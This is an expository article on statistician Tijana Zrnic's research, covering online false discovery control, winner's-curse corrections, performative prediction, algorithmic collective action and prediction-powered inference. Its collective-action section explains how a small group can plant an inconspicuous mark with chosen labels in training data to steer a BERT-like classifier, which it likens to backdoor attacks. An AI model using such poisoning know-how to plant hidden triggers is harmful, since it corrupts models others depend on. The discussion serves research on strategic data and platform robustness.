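# Tijana Zrnic: her career and research, from Berkeley to Stanford

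## Training in Novi Sad and Berkeley, and first research on false discoveries

Tijana Zrnic is a statistician and machine-learning researcher at Stanford University. She is best known for her work on performative prediction, in which using a model changes the outcomes it predicts, and prediction-powered inference, which combines many model predictions with a few trusted measurements. She also studies selection bias, the subject of much of her early research. Her Stanford page, *Tijana Zrnic*, lists her as an assistant professor of statistics and of management science and engineering, with a courtesy appointment in computer science.

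### Education

Zrnic earned a BEng in electrical and computer engineering at the University of Novi Sad, in her home city in Serbia, according to Stanford Data Science's *Tijana Zrnic* page. In the acknowledgments of her doctoral thesis, *Prediction and Statistical Inference in Feedback Loops* (2023), she thanks Dragana Bajovic for mentoring her undergraduate thesis. She also thanks Babak Hassibi, who mentored her during a summer internship at Caltech and encouraged her to apply to PhD programmes. The CSAuthors database entry *Tijana Zrnic* lists two conference papers from before her doctorate, a 2016 paper on working out where a recording was made using traces of the electricity grid and a 2017 paper on clustering with the help of crowd workers.

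She then spent about six years in the department of electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley, and finished her PhD in spring 2023. Moritz Hardt and Michael Jordan advised her and co-chaired her thesis committee. The other members were the statisticians William Fithian and Bin Yu, and Zrnic writes that Fithian became something like a third adviser towards the end. Vitaly Feldman hosted her for a summer internship at Apple. She credits Aaditya Ramdas, a co-author on both of the 2018 papers below, with guiding her first PhD projects.

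### False discoveries in a stream of tests

Those first projects studied how error rates change when people run many statistical tests. A test starts from a null hypothesis, usually the claim that some treatment or change has no effect. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of getting data at least as extreme as the observed data. A researcher who rejects the null hypothesis whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less will reject a true one at most 5% of the time. A confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value at a stated rate, such as 95% of the time. Inference is valid when its error rate is no higher than stated.

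That guarantee covers one test. A company that tries a thousand useless changes to its website, testing each at the 5% level, should expect up to fifty "discoveries", all of them false. A common remedy, which goes back to Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, is to control the false discovery rate. Take the number of false rejections, divide it by the total number of rejections (or by one, if there are none), and average this ratio over imagined repetitions of the whole procedure:

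FDR = E[ false rejections / max(all rejections, 1) ].

Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure needs all the p-values at once. In online testing, hypotheses arrive one after another, possibly without end, and the analyst has to decide on each without knowing what comes later. *SAFFRON* (Ramdas, Zrnic, Wainwright and Jordan, 2018) improved on a family of methods that treat the permitted error as a budget. Each test spends some of the budget, and each discovery earns some back, since a longer list of discoveries can include more mistakes at the same false discovery rate. *SAFFRON* added a running estimate of how much of the budget goes to true null hypotheses, which lets the procedure spend the rest more freely.

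Existing methods of this kind assumed that each test ends before the next begins. This is rarely true in a large organisation, where teams start experiments when they like, the experiments overlap, and some run much longer than others. *Asynchronous Online Testing of Multiple Hypotheses* (Zrnic, Ramdas and Jordan, 2018) addresses these overlapping tests. Many tests that collect data until they reach a stopping rule need their error level in advance, because the level is part of the rule. The third test must therefore get its share of the error budget when it starts, while the second is still running and nobody knows whether it will make a discovery that adds to the budget.

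Two simple fixes fail. If an analyst assigns levels in the order in which tests finish, each test gets its level only at the end, too late for the stopping rule. If the analyst instead applies an existing method to the finished tests and ignores those in progress, the false discovery rate can exceed its target. For example, if a hundred tests all start before any of them ends, the method has no results to use and gives them all the same level. If that level is 1%, the tests are independent and no effect is real, the chance of at least one false discovery is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The false discovery rate is also about 63%, because every discovery is false. In a less extreme simulation with a target of 5%, Zrnic and colleagues found that ignoring unfinished tests kept the rate within the target only when at least 40% of the tested effects were real.

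Their solution gives each test a "conflict set" of other tests whose results the analyst can't yet use safely. When the procedure sets a new level, it assumes the worst about every test in that set. When discoveries refill the budget, this broadly means assuming that tests still running will add nothing to it. The same method handles tests that share data. Earlier theory assumed that p-values were either fully independent, which is optimistic when teams reuse data, or dependent in any way, which is very pessimistic. Zrnic and colleagues let each p-value depend in any way on a certain number of the p-values just before it, but required it to be independent of older ones.

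When the conflict sets are empty, the procedures reduce to known ones such as SAFFRON. As the sets grow without limit, the procedures behave more like alpha-spending, a generalisation of the old rule of dividing a fixed budget among all tests with no refills. More overlap therefore makes the test levels stricter and reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting real effects. Whether the overlap is worthwhile depends on how much time it saves. A weakness of the theory is its assumption that the number of tests that start before a given test ends is unrelated to that test's p-value. Zrnic and colleagues think this is reasonable for decentralised teams but leave the coordinated case open. Most of their proofs also concern a close relative of the false discovery rate, the ratio of the two averages instead of the average ratio, though the two rates were hard to tell apart in their simulations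 unless real effects were sparse.

According to the review *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022), other researchers soon derived asynchronous versions of another procedure, and Zrnic followed up in 2020 with methods for hypotheses that arrive in batches. These methods apply a Benjamini–Hochberg type of procedure within each batch and detect more than methods that test hypotheses one by one.

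### Questions chosen after seeing the data

In online testing, the method has to handle hypotheses that come from outside. Zrnic's next work on inference dealt with analysts who choose a question because of what the data show. Selective inference is the statistical term for inference that stays valid in this situation.

The simplest case is the winner's curse. Suppose a trial compares ten treatments, none of which has any effect, and the researchers report only the largest estimate. The ten estimates are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard error of 1. An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 on either side of the estimate. For a treatment the researchers named in advance, it covers zero 95% of the time. For the winner, it covers zero only if all ten estimates are below 1.96. (The chance that all ten are below −1.96 is negligible.) Each estimate is below 1.96 with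 probability 0.975, so all ten are with probability 0.975¹⁰, or about 78%. The real error rate is therefore about 22%, rather than the 5% the researchers state.

The classical fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by ten and makes all ten intervals valid at once, so it doesn't matter which one the researchers report. It widens the interval to 2.81 standard errors on either side. A sharper formula due to Benjamini and colleagues, for independent estimates, needs only 2.61. In her thesis Zrnic objects that neither width depends on how obvious the winner is. If one treatment beats the other nine by 20 standard errors, a repeat of the trial would almost certainly produce the same winner, so hardly any selection has taken place and the interval should shrink back towards 1.96. Other researchers compute intervals conditional on the selection that occurred. These intervals adapt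 to how clear the winner is, but they usually need strong assumptions about the distribution of the data, and they can become extremely wide when the top treatments are close.

Zrnic and Jordan (2020), in *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability*, made the choice itself less sensitive to the data. They built on differential privacy, which protects individual records by adding random noise to the results of an analysis. In the trial, researchers would add noise to each of the ten estimates, pick the treatment with the largest noisy value, and then compute an interval around that treatment's original estimate. The noise limits how much the choice reveals about the particular data set. The limit is defined by comparing the researchers with an oracle who knows how the data arise and how the researchers choose, but who has not seen the data. For nearly all data sets, any given choice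 must be at most e^η times as likely from the researchers as from the oracle. An ordinary interval computed at the stricter error level αe^(−η) then has a true error rate of about α or less (the full theorem adds a small allowance for untypical data). Adding more noise lowers η and narrows the intervals, but makes the researchers less likely to pick the real winner.

The method is a poor choice for the ten-treatment trial. With η = 1, and half of the error budget set aside for untypical data, their formula gives 2.60 standard errors on either side, practically the same as Benjamini's 2.61. It also requires noise on a scale of about six standard errors, which makes the choice of treatment nearly random. The method looks better with many candidates, because the width of the interval does not depend on their number, although the noise grows slowly with it. With 500 candidates, Bonferroni gives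 3.89 and the stability method still gives 2.60. The method also works for more complicated choices, such as selecting variables for a regression, and for data with dependence over time or space, which researchers cannot simply split into one half for choosing and another for measuring.

In *Locally Simultaneous Inference*, Zrnic and Fithian (2022) did without the noise. Researchers keep the actual winner and use a small part of the allowed error probability to rule out candidates that could not plausibly have won. They use the rest to apply a standard correction to the remaining candidates only. Zrnic and Fithian proved that the resulting interval is valid even though the list of plausible winners comes from the same data, which would normally be a reason for suspicion. The method resembles the conflict sets of 2018 in that the analyst prepares for the worst case only in the part of the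 problem where it could do harm.

In their example with two candidates, a 90% interval corrected for both extends 1.95 standard errors on either side, compared with 1.645 without correction. The method is cautious and drops the loser only when the two estimates are about 7.9 standard errors apart, which reduces the half-width to 1.67. The half-width stays above 1.645 because ruling out the loser uses some of the allowed 10% error.

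In *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, Zrnic and Fithian (2024) used a "zoom correction" to remove that remaining penalty for inference on the winner. The *Annals of Statistics* published the paper in 2025.

1. Take a hypothetical list of true values for all candidates, and note how far each lies below the best. Call this gap Δ.
2. Give each candidate a tolerance equal to the larger of r and Δ/2, and choose the smallest r for which the chance of any estimate missing its true value by more than its tolerance is at most α. Candidates far behind have tolerances so generous that they use up almost none of the error budget.
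3. Keep every hypothetical list for which the actual estimates stay within the tolerances. The values that the winner takes across these lists form its confidence interval.

Nobody can search through all possible lists, but Zrnic and Fithian proved that for each possible value of the winner it is enough to check a single worst-case list. If the analyst assumes nothing about how the estimates depend on each other, the distance r from the winner's estimate down to the lower end of the interval solves one equation:

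α = Σⱼ S( max{ r, (Dⱼ − r)/3 } ).

Here S(x) is a bound on the chance that a single estimate is off by more than x, and Dⱼ is the observed gap between the winner and candidate j. For the upper end, a plus sign replaces the minus inside the bracket, which makes the upper side the same length as the lower side or shorter. This makes sense because the winner's estimate tends to be too high.

In the trial with ten useless treatments, the gaps are nearly always small, so every term in the sum equals S(r) and r is 2.81, the same as Bonferroni's. Little improvement is possible when all ten treatments are real contenders. If nine of the treatments are 20 standard errors behind, their terms nearly vanish and r falls to 1.96, which gives the ordinary interval. For gaps in between, the method can be slow to improve on Bonferroni. The lower end of the interval improves only when the weakest candidate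 trails the winner by more than four Bonferroni half-widths, about 11 standard errors here.

Zrnic and Fithian concede that when data are close to normal and the pattern of dependence is known, a "hybrid" method by the economist Isaiah Andrews and colleagues is usually the most powerful, and they suggest building the zoom correction into it. The case for their own method is strongest when the dependence is unknown, as in Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Each vote affects the scores of two models at once, so the scores depend on each other in ways that are hard to describe. Zrnic and Fithian used the zoom correction to compute a set of models that contains the truly best one with 90% confidence. The set had six models when ranked by win rate, compared with nine using the Bonferroni correction. It had one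 model instead of two when ranked by Bradley–Terry score, which measures a model's strength while accounting for its opponents. But for one measure of accuracy among image classifiers, both methods returned the same three models.

All of this requires every candidate's score, and on a public leaderboard the losers' scores may be private. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) starts from a documented case in which Meta tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model and released the best. Yang and Chen cite both of Zrnic and Fithian's papers as related work, and note that the zoom correction needs information that an outside auditor lacks. They ask how many hidden variants there could be before a published lead stopped being statistically significant, given an assumption about how similar the variants are, and they do not apply either of Zrnic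 and Fithian's methods. Of 394 claims on the Open LLM Leaderboard that one provider's model beats a close rival from another, only three passed an ordinary test with no correction for selection, and one passed after a Bonferroni correction for 27 hidden variants. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard operators ask providers how many candidates they tried, and that a joint analysis can give a less conservative answer when all the candidates are disclosed.

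## Performative prediction: models that change what they predict

In selective inference, the analyst's questions depend on the data, but the true answers stay fixed. The other main subject of Zrnic's doctorate was performative prediction, where using a model can change the outcomes it predicts. Juan Perdomo, Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt set out the framework in *Performative Prediction* (2020).

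In their first example, a bank's model rates a loan applicant as high risk, so the bank charges a high interest rate. The higher payments make the applicant more likely to default, so the forecast helps cause the outcome it predicted. A forecast can also make its outcome less likely. For example, police who send patrols to places where a model predicts crime may deter the crime.

### Stability and optimality

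Let θ stand for the parameters of a model, such as the weights in a regression. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of features and outcomes that results when an institution makes decisions with model θ. Ordinary machine learning assumes that this distribution is the same for every model. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ predicts a data point z. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

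PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(Z; θ) ], with Z from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Such a model is hard to find because the bank doesn't know the map D and can't judge a new model on old data. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest average loss of any model on the data its own deployment produces. This comparison is weaker because it ignores how the data would change if the bank deployed another model.

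Institutions usually respond to shifting data by retraining. In the idealised version that Perdomo and colleagues studied, the bank repeats three steps:

1. Deploy the current model, θₜ.
2. Collect data from D(θₜ).
3. Find the model with the lowest average loss on those data, and make it θₜ₊₁.

If this process converges, it converges to a stable model. The framework assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data, so it doesn't cover borrowers who gradually learn how the bank works.

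In her thesis, Zrnic repeats an example from the 2020 paper in which the stable and optimal models differ. A coin has a feature x, which is either +1 or −1. The model predicts that the probability of heads is 1/2 + θx, while the true probability is 1/2 + µx + εθx. µ is the coin's bias without feedback, and ε is the strength of the feedback. The loss is the squared error.

If µ and ε are both 0.2, an analyst who ignores feedback picks θ = 0.2. Once that model is in use, the coin's bias becomes 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.24. Retraining once therefore gives 0.24, and retraining again gives 0.248. Each round closes four-fifths of the remaining gap to the stable value, µ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The optimal value is µ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.333.

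| Model | θ | Forecast of heads when x = +1 | Actual rate of heads | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores feedback | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The stable model's forecasts match the outcomes exactly. The optimal model overstates the coin's bias by almost seven percentage points but still has the lower loss, because overstating the bias makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict. Compared with the stable model, its inaccurate forecasts add about 0.004 to the loss, while the reduction in the coin's randomness removes about 0.009.

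### When retraining converges

The main theorem of the 2020 paper gives conditions under which retraining reaches a stable model. It has three assumptions:

- The loss is smooth. Its gradient, the slope that training follows, changes by at most β times any change in the parameters or in the data point.
- The loss is strongly convex. As a function of the parameters it is shaped like a bowl, with an upward curvature of at least γ everywhere.
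- The data are ε-sensitive. If two models differ by a distance d, the data they produce differ by at most εd. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the points of one distribution to obtain the other.

If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. If two models are a distance d apart, their data differ by at most εd, so the gradients used in the next round of training differ by at most βεd. For a loss with curvature γ, that difference can move the minimum by at most βεd/γ. Retraining therefore brings the two models closer together when εβ/γ is below one. If the ratio is one half, ten rounds of retraining reduce the distance to the stable model about a thousandfold.

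Without any one of these conditions, retraining can fail. Suppose the model is a single guess between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 whenever the guess is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable model exists. Perdomo and colleagues also constructed a case with a convex but not strongly convex loss, in which retraining jumps between −1 and 1 however weak the feedback is. The number of samples per round in their finite-sample theorem grows exponentially with the number of features, which is a problem for a real bank with limited data.

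They tested retraining in a simulated credit market, using 18,357 records from a credit-scoring data set on Kaggle, a data-science competition site. About 45% of the borrowers in the sample had defaulted. The bank's model was a logistic regression on ten features, and borrowers could change three of them: their use of available credit, their number of open credit lines and their number of real-estate loans. Each borrower shifted these features to look less risky, and the parameter ε set how easy the changes were.

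Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. Here γ was about 0.054 and β was at least 2, so the theorem could only cover values of ε below about 0.027, and only one of the values they tested, 0.01, was that small. They also tried a form of retraining that needs less computation because it takes a single gradient step per round. None of the tested values met the condition for that version, but it also converged when ε was small. The conditions were therefore stricter than these data required, although no weaker bound on ε would work for every problem.

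The simulation is weak evidence of how real borrowers behave, because the researchers specified the reaction themselves. It also leaves out the mechanism of the bank-loan example, since nothing the bank does affects anyone's chance of default. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a survey by Podimata (2025), distinguishes gaming from improvement. For example, a student may change schools to get a better class rank, which is gaming, or study more, which is improvement. The simulated borrowers can only game the model, whereas a real borrower who pays down debt may become less likely to default. The simulated borrowers also know the bank's exact model, but Podimata notes that people seldom have full information about the rule used to judge them.

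Strong convexity is harder to defend, because it fails for neural networks. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, assumed instead that the loss is strongly convex in the model's predictions rather than its parameters, which is true of squared error even when the predictions come from a neural network. They also assumed that similar predictions produce similar data, because people react to what a model predicts and usually never see its parameters.

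In exchange, they had to assume a stricter limit on how the data react to the model. They measured that reaction with the χ² divergence instead of the earth mover's distance, which they proved would not have been enough. The χ² divergence is finite only if a new model doesn't lead people to adopt feature values that were previously impossible. The guarantee is also weaker for neural networks, because retraining only ends up near a stable model, and how near depends on how well the network can approximate the ideal predictions.

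Mofakhami and colleagues tested this on the Kaggle data with a small network. In their simulation, a rejected applicant returns with the changeable features of another, randomly selected applicant. Retraining converged in the settings the theory covers. In those settings, however, every applicant has at least a two-thirds chance of rejection whatever the model predicts, so the model has only a modest influence on the data. Their reply shows that the framework can still apply to neural networks in principle, but only when the feedback is fairly weak.

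### Is a stable model a good one?

The 2020 paper proved that when the loss is strongly convex and not too sensitive to the data, the distance between stable and optimal models is at most proportional to ε/γ. Stability is therefore a reasonable substitute for optimality when feedback is weak, but not when it is strong. In *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), John Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic turned to minimising the performative risk directly. This risk can be non-convex even when the loss is convex, which makes it harder to minimise. They identified conditions under which the risk is also convex, and developed algorithms that use this structure to find the optimum with less data than general-purpose search methods.

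Zrnic continued this work with Meena Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022). Regret is the extra loss a decision-maker incurs while learning. It matters here because the only way to find out how people react to a model is to deploy it. According to Mofakhami and colleagues, the paper's algorithm finds nearly optimal models without assuming convexity. But to get within δ of the optimum, it may need a number of rounds proportional to 1/δᵈ, where d measures the problem's dimension. If d is 3, ten times the precision takes a thousand times as many rounds. Retraining towards a stable model needs only a fixed number of extra rounds for each tenfold gain in precision.

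Zrnic and Licong Lin pursued the same goal in a later paper, *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, presented at ICML in 2024. In statistics, a plug-in method estimates an unknown part of a problem, here the distribution map, and then proceeds as if the estimate were correct.

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) returned to the value of stable predictions through an older debate. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In the 1950s Herbert Simon and others proved that forecasts matching the outcomes they cause do exist, but did not give an efficient way to find them. Perdomo gave an efficient method, in which the forecaster runs an algorithm that keeps its predictions calibrated from round to round, saves the prediction rule from every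 round, and applies one of them at random to each new case.

This method works when predictions affect outcomes but not features. Outcomes don't have to respond smoothly to predictions, so the method covers a school that gives extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of success falls below a cut-off. The 2020 theorem excludes such sudden jumps. When outcomes are binary, the method can also produce performatively stable forecasts.

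But Perdomo also showed that such forecasts can have the largest possible error. Suppose that an event's true probability is one percentage point above any forecast of 50% or less, and one point below any higher forecast. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly above 50% will be almost perfectly calibrated, but the average squared error will be about 0.25, the highest possible in this example. Always forecasting 0% or always forecasting 100% would give an average squared error of only 0.01.

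So a forecaster in this setting can always match the outcomes, but that isn't enough. This counts against stability as a goal and supports Zrnic's work on optimality. It does not settle which outcomes a forecaster should steer people towards. In Perdomo's example, forecasts of 0% and 100% are equally accurate, but if the event is heart disease, 0% is clearly preferable. The framework accounts for that preference only if someone builds it into the loss.

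### Collective action

In the work so far, an institution chooses a model and people react. Zrnic had already considered the reverse, with the population moving first, in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021), written with Eric Mazumdar, Shankar Sastry and Michael Jordan. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), she, Hardt, Mazumdar and Mendler-Dünner asked how many people have to coordinate to control what a platform's algorithm learns. Their motivating case was gig workers, who depend on algorithms that rank and classify them, but whose individual data make no difference to a model that learns from everyone.

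In their model, a fraction α of the population forms a collective and changes its data according to an agreed strategy. The platform then trains its algorithm on the mixture of altered and ordinary data. To plant a signal, for example, members add an inconspicuous mark to their data, such as unusual formatting in a résumé, and attach the label they want the algorithm to associate with it. The collective succeeds if the trained algorithm assigns that label to people who add the mark later. The critical mass is the smallest α that achieves a given rate of success.

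For a platform that learns the best possible classifier, the success rate is at least

1 − ((1 − α)/α) · Δ · ξ.

Here ξ is the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal, and Δ, which is at most 1, measures how much less likely the desired label is than the most likely alternative in those data. Suppose the signal appears in one in 10,000 ordinary résumés and Δ is 1. Then a collective of 0.1% of the population is enough for a 90% success rate. About ten out of eleven résumés with the signal come from the collective, so the classifier learns the collective's label for it.

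The experiments used almost 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers. A language model similar to Google's BERT tagged each résumé with skills from a list of ten in information technology, and the researchers trained it more than two thousand times. When members could alter both the résumé and its label, they succeeded almost completely with fewer than a hundred résumés, a fraction of a percent of the total. Workers often can't change their labels, so the researchers also tested a strategy in which only members who already have the desired label add the signal. This also worked reliably but required a few hundred résumés.

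As long as the signal was unique, its position in the résumé made little difference. Better-trained models were easier to influence. When Hardt and colleagues replaced some of the labels with random ones, which weakened the other patterns in the data, the collective needed fewer members, as the theory predicted.

These results are strong evidence that small groups can influence a platform that isn't looking for them. They are weaker evidence about a platform that defends itself, for instance by stripping out unusual characters, because the firm in the model trains on whatever data it receives. The strategy is also technically close to the "backdoor" attacks that security researchers study. Hardt and colleagues regard it as legitimate because workers and platforms have different interests, but the mathematics also applies to groups without a fair complaint.

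Other researchers have extended the idea. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) improves on the 2023 bounds and concludes that larger platforms may be more vulnerable. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) reports a similar résumé experiment in which two groups insert different characters into the same training data.

### Looking ahead

At Stanford, Zrnic returned to the subject with Mendler-Dünner and Haiqing Zhu of the Australian National University. In *Look-Ahead Reasoning on Learning Platforms* (2025), they combined the 2020 framework with collective action. They considered users who know that others are also adapting to the algorithm. For example, a job applicant might avoid a popular buzzword because it will lose its value once everyone uses it.

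They took level-k thinking from behavioural economics. Level-0 users leave their data alone. Level-1 users respond to the current model, as the borrowers did in the credit simulation. Level-2 users assume that everyone else is at level 1, work out which model the platform would train on the resulting data, and respond to that. Users at each higher level likewise assume that everyone else is one level below them.

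Retraining converges for any mixture of levels under the same condition as in 2020, ε < γ/β. It converges faster when users think at higher levels. If everyone is at level k, each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ. When εβ/γ is one half, for example, each round at least halves the distance with level-1 users and cuts it to an eighth or less with level-3 users. But the stable model is the same at every level, and so is the users' welfare once retraining reaches it, because the next model is then identical to the current one and users gain nothing by looking ahead.

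Coordination can change the stable model. Zhu and colleagues define its benefit as the difference in users' average utility between the best joint strategy and selfish behaviour. In one example, users want the model's predictions to match a target, and they can change their labels but not their features. A selfish user has no influence on the model and reports the true label. If everyone reports the target instead, the platform learns to predict it, and the benefit can be as large as the gap between the target and the true label.

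In other cases coordination brings no benefit. If users want exactly what the platform wants, selfish behaviour already gives them the best result. If users gain exactly what the platform loses, what they lose by distorting their data cancels out what they gain by steering the model. Coordination helps when the interests of users and the platform only partly overlap, as in the label example, where both care about the predictions but want different things from them. Zhu and colleagues also studied populations in which some users coordinate and others act selfishly. Wider participation made retraining more stable, but a larger collective did not always leave its members better off.

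## The 2023 thesis and prediction-powered inference

Zrnic's doctoral thesis, *Prediction and Statistical Inference in Feedback Loops*, combined her two lines of work. The first half covers performative prediction and collective action. The second covers selective inference and the newer subject of using machine-learning predictions as data in scientific studies. Zrnic argues that classical methods assume a fixed target, such as the average effect of a treatment, but that the target changes in modern practice, where "predictions and inferences beget other predictions and inferences".

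In the first half of the thesis, the feedback is literal, because using a model changes the outcomes it predicts. In the second half, the model's errors carry over into people's conclusions without changing the facts, as when biologists analyse predicted protein structures.

Zrnic calls all of this feedback, but adds that dealing with it successfully means different things in different contexts. The word arguably covers two separate problems, which she does not distinguish in her introduction. In the inference chapters, only the error rates go wrong, because the output of one analysis has become the input of another. That is more of a chain than a loop, unless later models learn from the faulty conclusions. But both halves share a broken assumption, that the data are independent of earlier models and choices.

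### Correcting predictions with a few labels

The last chapter of the thesis presents prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Zrnic developed at Berkeley with Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates, Clara Fannjiang and Michael Jordan. *Science* published the method in 2023. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a scientist who has a small set of gold-standard labels, which are trusted measurements that are expensive to collect, and a model that can cheaply predict the outcome for a much larger set of unlabelled cases.

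Treating a model's predictions as measurements can produce a confidence interval that misses the true value. Suppose that half of all cases are positive, but the model labels 55% positive. With 10,000 predictions, the usual 95% interval runs from about 54% to 56%, which excludes the correct 50%. More predictions make the problem worse, because the interval shrinks around the wrong value.

In a simulation in *A Moment-Based Generalization to Post-Prediction Inference* (Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues, 2025), this shortcut indicated an effect in every run although the true effect was zero. Its intervals were about half as wide as those from the labelled data alone, so the false result looked unusually precise.

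PPI uses the labels to measure the model's average error and then removes that error from the predictions. Write f(X) for the model's prediction, Y for the true outcome, n for the number of labelled cases and N for the number of unlabelled ones. The estimate of the average outcome is

average of f(X) over the N unlabelled cases + average of Y − f(X) over the n labelled cases.

Angelopoulos and colleagues call the correction for the model's errors the rectifier. If the model predicts half a point too much on average, the second term is about minus half a point. The estimate is unbiased however poor the model is, since the expected prediction cancels out and leaves the expected outcome. Its variance is

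Var(f(X))/N + Var(Y − f(X))/n,

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this on either side. With many unlabelled cases the first part is tiny. The second depends on how much the model's errors vary, whereas the variance from labels alone is Var(Y)/n. PPI therefore helps when the errors vary less than the outcomes themselves.

For example, a scientist might have 100 labelled cases, 10,000 unlabelled ones and a yes/no outcome that is positive about half the time. The model is wrong in 10% of cases, with as many false positives as false negatives. The variance of Y is 0.25, so the labels alone give a margin of 1.96 × √(0.25/100), or 0.098. The error Y − f(X) is +1 in 5% of cases, −1 in another 5% and otherwise zero, so its variance is 0.10. The PPI margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/10,000 + 0.10/100), or about 0.063. Without the model, the scientist would need about 244 labels to get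 the same margin.

If the model labels 53% of the unlabelled cases positive, and makes six false positives and four false negatives on the 100 labelled cases, the correction is −2 percentage points. The estimate is then 51%, give or take 6.3 points. Even with unlimited unlabelled cases, the margin would still be 6.2 points, because the scientist has only 100 labels from which to estimate the model's errors.

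The same idea works for medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients. Each of these minimises an average loss, so the average slope of the loss is zero there. For each candidate value, PPI estimates the slope from the predictions, corrects it with the labels, and keeps the value if the slope could plausibly be zero.

### What the method assumes

Basic PPI requires the labelled and unlabelled cases to be random draws from the same population. If a hospital labels only its clearest scans, on which the model rarely errs, the correction will be wrong for the rest, and labelling more clear scans won't fix it.

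The method assumes nothing about how accurate the model is or how it works. But the model must not be trained on the labels used to correct it, since it would probably make fewer mistakes on those cases than on new ones. Zrnic's later work on cross-prediction removes this restriction. The simple interval relies on a normal approximation, which needs a reasonable number of labels, but Angelopoulos and colleagues give other versions that don't use the approximation.

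They also relax the sampling assumption in two situations. If the mix of cases differs between the two data sets in a known way, the analyst can reweight the labelled cases to match. If only the frequency of each class has changed, the analyst can learn from the labelled data how often the model confuses one class with another, then use those rates to estimate the new frequencies from its predictions. The team used the second approach to count plankton in 329,832 underwater images from 2014, with 421,238 labelled images from 2013, and the interval contained the true count. This approach fails if the plankton look different from one year to the next, because the model's confusion rates then change.

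*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes the method's main strength as using predictions without ever treating them as the truth. It also lists later extensions for labels that are not a simple random sample.

### Proteins and galaxies

One of the paper's applications uses AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Cells often modify proteins chemically after building them, and biologists wanted to know whether these modifications are more common in "intrinsically disordered" regions, which have no fixed shape. An earlier study had answered the question by treating AlphaFold-based predictions of disorder as data.

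Angelopoulos and colleagues had 10,803 data points with known labels. In each of 100 trials, they kept the labels of a random subset and hid the others. They computed one PPI interval for the share of modified sites that were in disordered regions and another for the same share among unmodified sites, then combined the two into an interval for the odds ratio. PPI needed 316 labels to show that the odds ratio was above one, while the classical method needed 799. Treating the predictions as true labels gave the right direction but greatly overstated the strength of the association.

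In another application, the team estimated the share of galaxies with spiral arms from 1,364,122 images that volunteers had labelled for the Galaxy Zoo 2 project. A computer-vision model supplied the predictions. To show that more than 20% of the galaxies had spiral arms, PPI needed 189 labels, while the classical method needed 449.

These were among the largest savings. Across the six applications in which the team compared label counts, PPI needed 15% to 60% fewer labels, with the smallest saving in a study of gene expression. In every application, the interval that treated predictions as data missed the true value, which the researchers could check because they knew all the labels. But in most of the applications they also chose the labelled cases at random, so the results show how much PPI can save when its sampling assumption holds, not how often that assumption holds in practice.

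### Older relatives

Mozer (2026) shows in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that the formula for the mean is identical to an estimator that Cassel and colleagues published in 1976. Survey statisticians often have background information, such as census records, about a whole population but can interview only a sample. They can predict everyone's answer from the records and then correct the average using the prediction errors in the sample. The guarantee that a bad model doesn't invalidate the result also comes from survey statistics.

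Mozer thinks the literature on PPI does not fully acknowledge this debt. That seems a little harsh on the original paper. In it, Angelopoulos and colleagues call their estimator of the mean "the difference estimator", present their results as a generalisation of survey methods, and cite related work on missing data. In *Another look at statistical inference with machine learning-imputed data* (2024), Gronsbell, Gao and colleagues make the connection to missing data precise for a broad class of problems. If the unlabelled cases are treated as having missing outcomes, PPI belongs to a family of estimators that statisticians developed in the 1990s, but is not generally the most efficient of them.

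The most similar recent method is post-prediction inference, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2020. It uses the labelled cases to model how true outcomes relate to predictions, then adjusts the predictions for the unlabelled cases. It assumes that the remaining errors are unrelated to the variable under study. A study of age and income would break that assumption, for instance, if the model underestimated older people's incomes. Salerno and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2020 method, compared it with PPI in the simulation where the naive analysis always found a false effect. The 2020 method's 95% intervals contained the true value only about 15% of the time, compared with about 95% for PPI's.

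PPI's originality lies in its scope rather than its formula for the mean. It applies the correction to a wide range of quantities and to any pre-trained model, without the assumptions of the 2020 method. Mozer credits PPI with extending beyond standard quantities and with providing accessible software. Ideas have also moved from PPI into survey research. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) applies a version of PPI with survey weights to opinion research.

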